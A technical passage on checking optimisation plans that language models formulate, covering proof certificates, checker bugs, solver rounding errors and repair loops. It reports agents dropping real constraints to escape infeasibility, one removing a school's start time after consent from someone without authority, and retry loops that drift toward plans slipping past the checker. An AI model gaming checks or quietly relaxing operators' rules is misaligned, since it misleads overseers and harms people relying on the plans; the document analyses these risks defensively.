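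This argument fails when the formulation contains a spurious constraint, because that constraint can exclude the operator's cheapest plan. The rule b ≥ 40 excludes the cheapest plan, a = 70, b = 30, so the solver returns a plan that passes the check but costs 300 more.

Some extra constraints are harmless. A symmetry-breaking constraint for two identical trucks excludes many valid plans, but it always leaves at least one of the cheapest. The solver's plan can't cost more than that one, so it is optimal if it passes the check.

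The objective also has to be right, and recomputing the plan's cost doesn't fully confirm that it is. Suppose demand is 80 and unit B's price has fallen to 10, but the formulation still uses 50. The solver returns a = 80, b = 0 at a cost of 1,600. This plan satisfies every invariant, and the checker also computes 1,600, because B is idle and its price doesn't affect the total. The best plan is a = 0, b = 80, which costs 800.

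To rely on this result, an operator therefore has to confirm that the prices are right and that the formulation contains nothing stricter than the invariants. The reversed containment test checks the second condition. If the formulation mostly copies the operator's rules, comparing the two line by line may be enough.

### Proofs for whole-number problems

Multipliers alone usually can't prove optimality when variables must be whole numbers. If the two units run only in steps of 25 megawatts, the best plan is a = 50, b = 50, at a cost of 3,500. But the plan a = 70, b = 30 still satisfies all the linear rules and costs 2,900, so no combination of those rules can prove a lower bound above 2,900. A proof that 3,500 is optimal must also use the restriction to 25-megawatt steps.

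VIPR, the certificate format that Cheung and colleagues introduced in 2017, allows this. A VIPR certificate is a list of statements, and each one follows from earlier statements by a simple operation:

- Aggregation multiplies constraints and adds them up, as in the proofs above.
- Rounding uses the fact that a whole number no greater than 2.8 can't be greater than 2.
- A case split assumes that a whole number is either at most 2 or at least 3. Anything that follows in both cases is true in general.

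Let p and q be the number of 25-megawatt steps that units A and B run. The cost is 500p + 1,250q, the demand rule is p + q ≥ 4, and the emissions cap is 22.5p + 10q ≤ 75. Rounding leads to a very short proof:

1. Multiply the cap by 0.08 to get 1.8p + 0.8q ≤ 6. Multiply the demand rule by 0.8 to get 0.8p + 0.8q ≥ 3.2. Subtracting leaves p ≤ 2.8.
2. Since p is a whole number, p ≤ 2.
3. Multiply the demand rule by 1,250 and subtract 750 times p ≤ 2. The result is 500p + 1,250q ≥ 3,500.

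The plan p = 2, q = 2 costs 3,500, so it is optimal.

Solvers rely heavily on splitting the problem into cases, a method called branch and bound. The same bound then looks like this as a list of VIPR statements:

| Line | Statement | Reason | Assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p + q ≥ 4 | demand rule | – |
| 2 | 22.5p + 10q ≤ 75 | emissions cap | – |
| 3 | p ≤ 2 | assumption | line 3 |
| 4 | 500p + 1,250q ≥ 3,500 | 1,250 × line 1 − 750 × line 3 | line 3 |
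| 5 | p ≥ 3 | assumption | line 5 |
| 6 | 0 ≥ 2.5 | 10 × line 1 + 12.5 × line 5 − line 2 | line 5 |
| 7 | 500p + 1,250q ≥ 3,500 | lines 4 and 6 cover both cases | – |

Line 6 is a contradiction, so no permitted plan has p ≥ 3. The bound in line 4 holds in the only remaining case, so line 7 states it without assumptions. If the last line of a certificate is a contradiction that depends on no assumptions, the certificate proves that the problem has no feasible plan.

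A real search may involve millions of cases. The solver writes them as one flat list, so the checker can go through it line by line without knowing how the solver chose the cases. A certificate for a linear program needs at most one multiplier per constraint, but Cheung and colleagues point out that some integer problems may have no short certificate.

The format was tested on 107 problems with an experimental version of SCIP that calculates exactly. The table gives averages for the problems that SCIP solved both with and without writing a certificate, within an hour and a 10-gigabyte file limit.

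| | 39 easier problems | 13 numerically difficult problems |
|---|---|---|
| Solving without a certificate | 23.2 s | 22.9 s |
| Solving and writing a certificate | 48.0 s | 40.7 s |
| Removing unnecessary statements | 3.6 s | 2.2 s |
| Checking | 11.5 s | 5.3 s |
| Size as first written | 77 MB | 49 MB |
| Size after removing statements | 34 MB | 15 MB |
| Size after compression | 10 MB | 5 MB |

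On average, checking took far less time than solving, but the averages leave out the hardest cases. SCIP solved 54 of the 57 easier problems without writing certificates and 39 when it wrote them. Of the 50 difficult problems, it solved 23 without certificates and 14 with them. Part of the slowdown came from having to compute bounds with a slower method, because SCIP's fastest methods couldn't yet write certificates.

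In one extreme case, removing unnecessary statements reduced a certificate from 10 gigabytes to 8 kilobytes. The bound at the start of SCIP's search already equalled the optimal value, so the proof could omit the rest of the search, which had served only to find the plan.

### Rules that the solver adds

Solvers also add constraints of their own, called cuts, to shorten the search. A cut excludes fractional solutions but no whole-number plan that the rules permit. For example, the rule p ≤ 2 excludes p = 2.8 but no valid plan. A cut resembles a spurious constraint, but it follows from the other rules. If a rounding error makes a cut slightly too strict, the cut can exclude the best plan.

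Eifler and Gleixner (2023), in *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework*, added a widely used family of cuts to the exact version of SCIP, with a proof for each cut. Exact fractions would be slow, so they calculate the cuts in ordinary floating-point arithmetic and round every result in the direction that makes the cut looser. This weakens each cut slightly but ensures that it can't exclude a valid plan. The certificate derives each cut that SCIP uses through a case split, and a separate program adds small corrections for the rounding before the certificate is checked.

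They ran 132 benchmark problems three times each, with a two-hour limit. SCIP finished 158 of the 396 runs with the cuts and 130 without them, and the average solving time fell by 26.8 per cent. They also measured how much time certification added on 49 problems. Solving alone took 621.5 seconds on average, while solving, writing the certificate and checking it took 980.2 seconds, or 57.7 per cent longer. Checking took only about 40 of those seconds. One problem that SCIP solved in under two hours took almost eight hours with a certificate.

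An operator could require the same proof for any bound that a language model adds to speed up the search. A bound that follows from the invariants is a cut, and a certificate can show that it follows. If nobody can derive the bound, the operator should treat it as spurious.

### Errors in the certificate checker

A certificate lets the user trust a much smaller checker instead of a large solver, but the checker can also contain errors. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (Wood, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports certificates that viprchk, the standard checker for the VIPR format, handled incorrectly.

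In one example, the problem is to maximise x₁ + x₂, where each variable can be 0 or 1, so the optimum is 2. The forged certificate lists the solution x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, which has the value 1, and uses it to derive a false bound: that no solution can have a higher value. In July 2024, viprchk accepted this certificate as valid. A known solution proves only that the optimum is at least as good as that solution, so the bound doesn't follow. For the two units, the equivalent would be to argue that no plan can cost less than 3,200 because a plan with that cost exists.

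Wood and colleagues think an established solver is unlikely to write such a certificate. That is reasonable if the certificate comes straight from the solver. But if it passes through code that a language model wrote, an attacker might be able to forge one, so a checker has to handle certificates that no solver would produce.

The checker can also make the opposite error and reject a valid proof. To save memory, viprchk deletes each statement after the last line that uses it, taking that line's number from the certificate. When Wood and colleagues changed one of these numbers in a correct certificate, viprchk rejected the certificate.

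Their own checker turns the whole certificate into one large logical formula that is true exactly when the certificate is valid. They proved this equivalence with Why3, software for verifying programs and logical statements. An SMT solver evaluates the formula. The checker rejected the forged certificates, accepted the one with the changed line number, and found the errors they introduced by randomly altering numbers in other certificates.

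The SMT-based checker was slower than viprchk, even though it spread the work over several machines. It averaged 104 seconds on 56 easier problems, compared with 42 for viprchk, and 83 seconds on 50 numerically difficult ones, compared with 19. The formal proof covers only the logic, so an error could still occur in the roughly 4,500 lines of C++ that read the certificate and write the formula, or in the SMT solver.

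*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* mentions a VIPR checker with stronger guarantees. The checker uses CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, and its developers proved it correct in HOL4, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs.

### How often solvers are wrong

Most solvers use floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors can lead them to a wrong answer even if their code has no bugs. Hoen and Gleixner measured how often this happens inside SCIP. They ran a simplified version of SCIP that uses branch and bound without advanced presolving or cuts. They used exact arithmetic to check each decision to close a case, whether the solver had found a plan there or ruled out a better one.

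SCIP made no wrong decision on 55 of the 57 easier problems tested, although it ran out of time on 6 of these. Its final answer was still right on one of the remaining two problems and very slightly worse than the optimum on the other. On 50 problems that earlier researchers had selected for their numerical difficulties, SCIP made no wrong decision on 25, but it finished only 11 of those within the time limit.

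Individual errors were very rare. Only about 0.0002 per cent of decisions were wrong in the easier group and about 0.005 per cent in the difficult one. But one wrong decision can be enough to spoil the answer, as these minimisation problems show:

| Problem | SCIP's answer | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| dano3_4 | 576.4352247221 | 576.4352247072 |
| ns1866531 | 0 | 10 |
| bernd2 | 11,209 | 113,091 |
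| alu10_7 | 83 | at least 1,243,230, or no plan exists |
| aim-200 | no plan exists | 200 |

For ns1866531, bernd2 and alu10_7, SCIP accepted a plan that slightly violated the constraints. Once the integer variables were rounded, no values of the other variables could satisfy all the constraints. An exact check would reject such a plan, but a check with a tolerance might accept it. For aim-200, SCIP returned no plan to check, so only a proof could have revealed the error.

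Making SCIP's feasibility tolerance a thousand times stricter removed many, but not all, of the wrong plans. It also lengthened the search, which can introduce new errors.

These rates shouldn't be applied directly to an operator's problems. Hoen and Gleixner tested only one solver, with many of its usual features turned off, and half of their problems came from a collection chosen to be difficult. The results for the easier group suggest that a solver's rounding errors are a much smaller risk than a language model's omissions. An operator whose formulation mixes very large and very small numbers has more reason to worry, because a wide range of coefficients was one criterion for choosing the difficult problems.

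Programming errors are a separate risk, and measuring decisions in one solver reveals little about them. Tools for finding them are improving. *MIP-DD* (Hoen, Kamp and Gleixner, 2024) introduced a delta debugger for these solvers, which shrinks a problem as far as possible while it still triggers the bug, so that developers can examine a small example instead of a full industrial model.

### Which solvers supply proofs

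Since version 10.0, released in November 2025, the regular SCIP solver has offered exact solving as an option. The user sets one parameter to turn on exact mode and another to write a VIPR certificate. Exact mode has no tolerances, but it works only for linear and mixed-integer linear problems.

SCIP's exact mode is also much slower than its default floating-point mode. On a standard set of benchmark problems, with three runs each and a two-hour limit, exact mode finished 161 runs and the default mode finished 342. Among the runs that at least one tested configuration finished, exact mode took about eleven times as long on average. Much of this difference comes from features that exact mode doesn't support yet. When the developers turned those features off in the floating-point mode, exact mode took about three to four times as long.

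The numbers have to be exact from the start. Floating point stores 0.9 as a number very slightly above 0.9, so an exact proof that uses the stored value is about a slightly different emissions cap. SCIP reads 0.9 from a problem file as an exact fraction if the user turns on exact mode before creating the problem.

SCIP's certificate leaves another gap because the proof starts only after presolving, the step in which the solver simplifies the problem, for example by removing redundant constraints and fixing variables. The certificate proves a bound for the simplified problem, and SCIP separately records the information needed to check the final plan against the original one. That check would reveal a presolving bug that deleted the emissions cap, but not one that added the rule b ≥ 40. The plan a = 60, b = 40 would pass, and the certificate would confirm 3,200 as the optimum. Users can have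 presolving certified separately, but only for problems whose variables are all yes/no and whose data are all whole numbers. Turning presolving off should close the gap, but the search would take longer.

Proof logging is more common in neighbouring fields. Eifler and Gleixner describe it as standard for SAT solvers, which decide whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a set of logical conditions. Researchers have extended it to solvers that handle linear constraints on yes/no variables, and Wood and colleagues point to similar work on constraint programming, which many schedulers use. Eifler and Gleixner also found that VIPR certificates take longer to write but much less time to check than those in one project on yes/no problems, because VIPR allows only very simple steps.

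*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* states that virtually all available mixed-integer solvers are floating-point solvers, which by design can't produce independently verifiable certificates of correctness. Wood and colleagues count the commercial solvers Gurobi and CPLEX among them. An operator who uses either should therefore not expect a complete proof of optimality for a problem with whole-number variables.

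For linear programs, these solvers do report approximate multipliers, usually under the name "dual values" or "shadow prices". The operator can turn them into a rigorous bound with a method called safe bounding, which Hoen and Gleixner used to check most of SCIP's decisions. Suppose the solver reports 74.001 for demand instead of 74, and 60 for the emissions cap. Combining the operator's rules in exact arithmetic gives:

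20.001a + 50.001b ≥ 2,900.1

The left side exceeds the cost by 0.001a + 0.001b, which is at most 0.17 because the ratings limit a to 90 and b to 80. Any permitted plan therefore costs at least 2,899.93, so the plan at 2,900 is within 0.07 of the optimum. The method needs a finite limit on every variable that requires a correction, so it would fail here if the operator's file had no rating for one of the units.

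Requiring variables to be whole numbers only removes plans, so the same bound remains valid, but it is weaker. With steps of 25 megawatts, the plan a = 50, b = 50 costs 3,500 and is optimal, but the bound proves only that it costs at most about 600 more than the best plan. Hoen and Gleixner suggest turning a floating-point solver's correct decisions into a partial certificate, which an exact solver would then complete. They haven't yet extended their method to presolving and cuts, which commercial solvers use heavily.

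## What should happen when a plan fails, or when no plan can pass?

When the checker rejects a plan, the operator still needs one. For a = 90, b = 10, the checker reports that emissions exceed the cap by 10, and the operator can respond in several ways.

| Response | Result in this case | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Add the violated invariant and solve again | a = 70, b = 30 at 2,900 | Other errors stay in the formulation |
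| Send the violation to the language model | Probably a formulation with a cap | The rewrite adds new errors, or repeated attempts find a gap in the checker |
| Fall back to a stored plan | For example a = 50, b = 50 at 3,500 | The stored plan doesn't fit today's conditions |
| Ask a person | Depends on the person | It takes time, and the person may approve something they don't understand |

### Solving again with the operator's own rule

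The safest repair is to copy the emissions cap from the operator's definition directly into the solver's input, so the language model can't get it wrong a second time. The new plan needs a full check because the formulation may be missing other invariants. If the formulation lacks both the cap and unit A's rating, the solver returns a = 100, b = 0. Adding only the rating gives a = 90, b = 10, and adding the cap too gives a = 70, b = 30. Each round adds at least one invariant, so the two units need six rounds at most.

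This repair can't remove a spurious constraint. If the formulation also contained the invented rule a ≥ 75, adding the real cap would make the solver return "infeasible", even though a = 70, b = 30 satisfies every invariant.

Adding every invariant before the first solve would be better still, but it isn't always possible. Some invariants exist only as code that a solver can't read, such as a simulation of the voltages on a network. Others come in families too large to write out. In a routing problem with 20 customers, the rule against detached loops applies to more than a million groups of customers, so it makes sense to add it only for the groups where a plan breaks it.

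### Sending the violation back

The language model can sometimes fix the cause of a violation, such as a wrong index that caused errors in several constraints. But it may rewrite parts that were correct. Guards like ReLoop's, which restore the earlier code after a bad repair, reduce this risk but don't remove it.

*ORPilot* (Xie, 2026) describes an open-source system that interviews a business user, collects the data and writes the solver code. The system sends the code back to the language model after an error or an "infeasible" or "unbounded" status, but it doesn't check plans with an "optimal" status. Xie tried having a language model judge those plans, but in preliminary experiments this caused more problems than it solved. Like Lian and colleagues, Xie warns that a false alarm can trigger a repair that spoils a correct solution.

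### Stored plans and people

A stored plan is safe only for the data it was made for. The plan a = 50, b = 50 emits 65, which is under the cap, but it fails if demand rises above 100. The units may also be unable to switch to it quickly enough. If unit A is running at 82 megawatts and can change by at most 30 in an hour, it can't get down to 50 within an hour. The operator should run stored plans through the same checker with current data, preferably before anyone needs them.

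A person can use knowledge that no invariant contains, but needs enough time, the right information and the authority to change the rule in question. An engineer can act on a message like "Emissions are 85 and the cap is 75", but would mostly just try again if told only "plan rejected". People who receive many false alarms will probably start approving plans without looking.

### Why retries search for gaps in the checker

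A checker that tests a rule correctly will reject any plan that breaks it, no matter how many attempts came before. For example, a plan with emissions of 85 will always fail a cap of 75. But each new attempt is another chance for a plan to pass with a fault the checker doesn't test for, as with OptimAI's verifier.

Suppose the two units run for a day, and the checker compares total output with total demand for the day instead of testing each hour. A plan that produces 90 megawatts in one hour and 110 in the next would pass, although demand is 100 in both. Perhaps only a few formulations contain an error that leads to such a plan. But the loop discards formulations with errors the checker detects and requests new ones, so the errors that remain are increasingly those the checker misses.

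If one attempt in 50 produces a bad plan that passes, and the checker rejects all the others, the chance of accepting a bad plan reaches 33 per cent after 20 independent attempts. Detailed feedback can make the search faster, because each message reveals which rules the checker tests and how closely. A language model can get a bad plan accepted without trying to cheat, just by changing the formulation until the messages stop.

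The operator can limit this search in a few ways:

- Allow only a small number of attempts per decision, and count them outside the generated code, so that a restart doesn't reset the count.
- Keep one test out of the loop. The containment test is a good candidate: the operator runs it once, on the formulation behind the accepted plan, and never sends the result to the language model.
- Have a person look at any plan that passes after several rejections, together with a list of the constraints that changed between attempts.
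- Stop as soon as there is proof that no plan can satisfy the invariants.

Vaguer feedback would also slow the search, but it would make genuine repairs harder. An operator with a second test in reserve can risk telling the model exactly which rule the plan broke.

### When no plan exists

In the outage mentioned at the start, a fault limits unit A to 10 megawatts while demand stays at 100. The proof that no plan exists takes two lines:

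a ≤ 10 and b ≤ 80 together give a + b ≤ 90
but the demand rule requires a + b ≥ 100

Subtracting one from the other gives 0 ≥ 10, which is impossible. As with the dual certificates for optimal plans, anyone can check this proof by arithmetic, provided the three rules come from the operator's file. A solver that runs out of time without finding a plan has not proved that no plan exists, so the operator's software should treat a timeout separately from a proof of infeasibility.

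A language model that receives only the word "infeasible" has none of this information. Its task is to produce working code, and the quickest way to do that is to remove a constraint. If it drops b ≤ 80, the solver returns a = 10, b = 90 at a cost of 4,700 and reports "optimal". The independent checker finds unit B 10 megawatts over its rating and rejects the plan. Since no valid plan exists, any later plan that passes must violate a constraint in a way the checker misses.

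ORPilot currently treats every "infeasible" status as a mistake to repair. Xie proposes that it try again only when a modelling error caused the infeasibility, and that it tell the user and stop when the user's own constraints or data conflict. A small classifier, not yet built into ORPilot, would distinguish the two cases using the solver's status codes, the structure of the constraints and features that a language model extracts.

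Xie's main concern is that pointless retries waste time and money until the system gives up. It would be worse if a retry produced a plan by dropping a real limit. ORPilot has no check on optimal plans, so if a retry dropped unit B's rating, the plan a = 10, b = 90 would go straight to the component that writes the user's report. Xie also lists "a missing relaxation" among the modelling errors that a retry should fix. That wording is risky because the operator should decide whether to relax a real limit.

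An operator with an invariant set doesn't need a trained classifier. A solver can test the invariants alone, without the formulation:

| Formulation | Invariants alone | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| infeasible | feasible | The formulation is too strict, for example because the cap says 7.5 | Repair the formulation |
| infeasible | infeasible | No acceptable plan exists | Stop and ask the operator |
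| feasible | infeasible | The formulation has lost a constraint | Discard the plan, then ask the operator |

The third row is the outage case after the language model has dropped b ≤ 80. This test also helps against planted text. If a forged message gives unit A's maximum output as 10 megawatts, the formulation becomes infeasible, but the operator's own measurements still give 90 and the invariants still allow a = 70, b = 30.

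If some invariants exist only as code, the solver can still test whether the others conflict. If it proves that they do, no plan can pass the full set, because adding rules can't make a plan feasible. But a plan that satisfies the others doesn't show that any plan can pass the full set.

### Finding the rules that conflict

A result of "infeasible" doesn't identify which rules conflict. Many solvers can find a minimal conflicting set, also known as an irreducible infeasible subsystem, which is a group of constraints that no plan can satisfy together. Removing any one of them makes the rest satisfiable.

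A simple way to find such a set is to remove one constraint at a time and solve again, putting the constraint back only if the problem has become feasible without it. In the outage, this removes the emissions cap and the two rules against negative output, leaving the limit on unit A, the rating of unit B and the demand rule. The operator can then see what giving up each of them would mean.

| Rule that gives way | Cheapest plan | Cost | What it would mean |
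|---|---|---|---|
| a ≤ 10, back to 90 | a = 70, b = 30 | 2,900 | Unit A would have to produce 60 megawatts more than it can |
| b ≤ 80 | a = 10, b = 90 | 4,700 | Unit B runs 10 megawatts above its rating |
| Demand, lowered to 90 | a = 10, b = 80 | 4,200 | 10 megawatts of demand go unserved |

The cheapest plan ignores the fault, so neither a solver nor a language model should choose a plan by cost. Only lowering demand produces a plan that the equipment can carry out within its limits, and somebody still has to decide which customers lose power.

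Xie suggests translating such sets into plain language, for example by telling a user that weekly production capacity conflicts with the minimum demand in week 3. This would be far more useful than a generic failure message, but it can go wrong in two ways.

A problem can contain several conflicts, but the solver may report only one. If demand were 130 during the outage, repairing unit A wouldn't be enough, because the emissions cap and unit B's rating limit total output to about 128 even when unit A is working. The operator has to check for conflicts again after resolving the first.

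The conflicting set also has to come from the invariants. In the formulation with a cap of 7.5, the set contains that cap, the demand rule and a ≥ 0. An explanation based on that set would mislead the operator into thinking the emissions limit is too strict for current demand. Comparing each member of the set with the operator's file shows that the cap is wrong.

### A school that lost its start time

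*Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) shows what can happen when a language model is free to change the constraints during a conversation. Its example, simplified from a real problem in San Francisco, has ten schools that must each start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30. Stakeholders want to spread students across the three times, which saves on buses, and to keep changes to the current schedule small. Both are preferences, and the only hard rule is that every school gets exactly one start time.

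The 436 stakeholders were also language models. Each had a role, such as parent or principal, and a hidden score for every schedule. They talked to optimisation agents of different designs, most of which ran on GPT-4.1.

In one conversation, the simulated principal of Everett Middle School asked for students to be spread out more, or for Everett to move to 9:30. The agent, which could write its own code, moved Everett and then offered to "allow some schools to not be assigned a time" as an experiment to show how tight the schedule was. The principal agreed. The agent's new code required exactly one start time for every school except McCoppin, a preschool with 225 students, which could have one or none. If McCoppin had no start time, the code also left it out of the average change in start times.

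Drossman and colleagues present this as an error that the principal had no way to detect, but the agent did disclose the idea and described it as an illustration. The published dialogue doesn't name the school. The principal agreed to "some schools" and the code picked McCoppin, a choice the paper calls arbitrary. Naming the school wouldn't have been enough, because consent has to come from the person responsible for the rule, and the principal of one school has no authority to take away another school's start time.

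An independent checker would have rejected any schedule in which McCoppin had no start time, whatever the two had agreed. It might also have caught a second mistake in the same conversation. The agent numbered McCoppin correctly but counted from zero for Everett, which gave it the number for Galileo High School in the paper's list. A checker that identified schools by name and stored the principal's request as a temporary rule would flag any schedule that didn't start Everett at 9:30.

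Drossman and colleagues also tested an agent that couldn't write code. Its four tools could fix or forbid a start time, change an objective's weight, cap an objective, or remove a constraint added earlier. The same simulated principal asked this agent to keep Everett at 9:30 and reduce the average change across the district. The agent replied that no schedule could keep the average change below 16 minutes with Everett at 9:30. It then offered to loosen the limit, try an earlier time for Everett, or protect particular schools.

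These restrictions didn't make the agent less useful. It found a schedule with the best possible score for 65.1 per cent of the stakeholders, compared with 54.8 per cent for the agent that wrote code but had the same kind of prompt and output. Its conversations were only slightly longer, at 6.5 turns instead of 6.1. The score measures how well a schedule suits one stakeholder, not how often an agent broke the hard rule, so it doesn't show how common cases like McCoppin's are. An operator who copies the design should make sure the removal tool can't delete the original rules.

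### Limits that the model had set itself

Removing constraints isn't always a breach. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *COOPA*, compared their system with the earlier OR-LLM-Agent on the design of a car's side structure. The designer must choose seven thicknesses that satisfy ten safety constraints, with three aims: low weight, low force on the passenger's pelvis, and low speed of the pillar that moves inwards in a crash. These aims conflict, so the designer wants to see a range of compromises.

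OR-LLM-Agent turned two of the aims into limits, capping force at 3.5 and speed at 12.0, numbers it had made up, and minimised weight. The solver reported the problem as infeasible. COOPA's search later found no design with a force below 3.59, so the force limit was probably impossible to meet. After the infeasible result, OR-LLM-Agent's debugging step deleted both limits and solved again. The resulting design weighed 23.59, with a force of 4.00 and a speed of 12.52.

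This design satisfies all ten safety constraints, so a check against the invariants would correctly accept it. But it doesn't fulfil the task, because the designer gets one extreme design, with the force exactly at its safety limit, instead of a choice of designs. COOPA returned 100 designs, including one that weighed 31.52 and had a force of 3.73. Chain-of-Experts, another older system, also began with an infeasible attempt and ended at the same minimum-weight design as OR-LLM-Agent.

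The two repairs differ in who had set the constraint:

| | School schedule | Car design |
|---|---|---|
| What the repair loosened or removed | The rule that every school gets a start time | Two limits on the aims |
| Who had set it | The school district | The language model |
| Does the result satisfy the invariants? | No, if McCoppin has no time | Yes |
| What the user loses | A firm rule | The choice between compromises |

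A repair step therefore needs to know where each constraint came from. In COOPA's formulations, every constraint carries a quotation from the problem description, so a limit of 3.5 with no supporting quotation would stand out as the model's own invention. But a quotation doesn't prove that the mathematics is right. In the COOPA paper, Li and colleagues show an objective with the correct quotation about an assembly line's capacity that adds up the speeds of all the stations, when the slowest station determines the output. For invariants, a safer label is an identifier from the operator's file, which the repair step can compare with the original.

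### Deciding in advance what may give way

A drone planner shows how a system can relax some requirements without touching others. Ping, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation*, let a person give a drone its task in ordinary language. A language model translates the instruction into signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold at certain times, and a solver looks for a flight path. If there is none, the repair works as follows:

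1. The solver finds a minimal conflicting set.
2. The system traces each constraint in the set back to the part of the instruction's translation that it came from, and to a time.
3. For each conflict, the language model chooses whether to relax the timing or the condition itself. It sees the original instruction but can't set any numbers.
4. The solver decides how much to relax, with a penalty for every bit of slack.
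5. The system writes the relaxed requirement out as a new specification and plans again, this time without slack.

In step 3, the language model doesn't receive the constraints on obstacles and no-fly zones. If a drone can't reach a roof within 60 seconds, the model can let it arrive late or stop short of the roof, but can't let it cut through a no-fly zone.

Xie wrote two months later that no language-model tool for optimisation yet used conflicting sets to explain infeasibility. The drone planner uses such sets, but for repair rather than explanation.

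The protection depends on separating every safety rule from the task. If the user says "stay away from the playground" and the system files this under the task, the repair may relax it. The translation can also be wrong. Ping and colleagues report that 98 per cent of translations matched the reference exactly on 4,000 test sentences, which leaves about 80 that didn't. No-fly zones taken from a map avoid this problem because they aren't translated.

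For the two units, the operator could decide that the ratings, the outage limit and the emissions cap must always hold, but that demand may go partly unmet in an emergency. The demand rule becomes a + b + s ≥ 100, where s is the unserved demand. In the outage, the smallest possible value of s is 10, with a = 10 and b = 80.

The penalty on s must exceed the cost of serving the last megawatt of demand. With both units healthy, that cost is 74 because of the emissions cap. If the penalty were only 60, the solver would leave 16.7 megawatts unserved on a normal day because that costs less, even though a plan for the full 100 exists. Solving twice is safer, first for the smallest shortage and then for the lowest cost with that shortage fixed.

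The plan a = 10, b = 80 still fails the check, because the demand rule in the invariant set requires 100. It should keep failing until somebody with the authority to cut supply lowers the figure to 90 for the duration of the outage. The checker then accepts the plan and records who changed the rule, and the figure returns to 100 when unit A is back.
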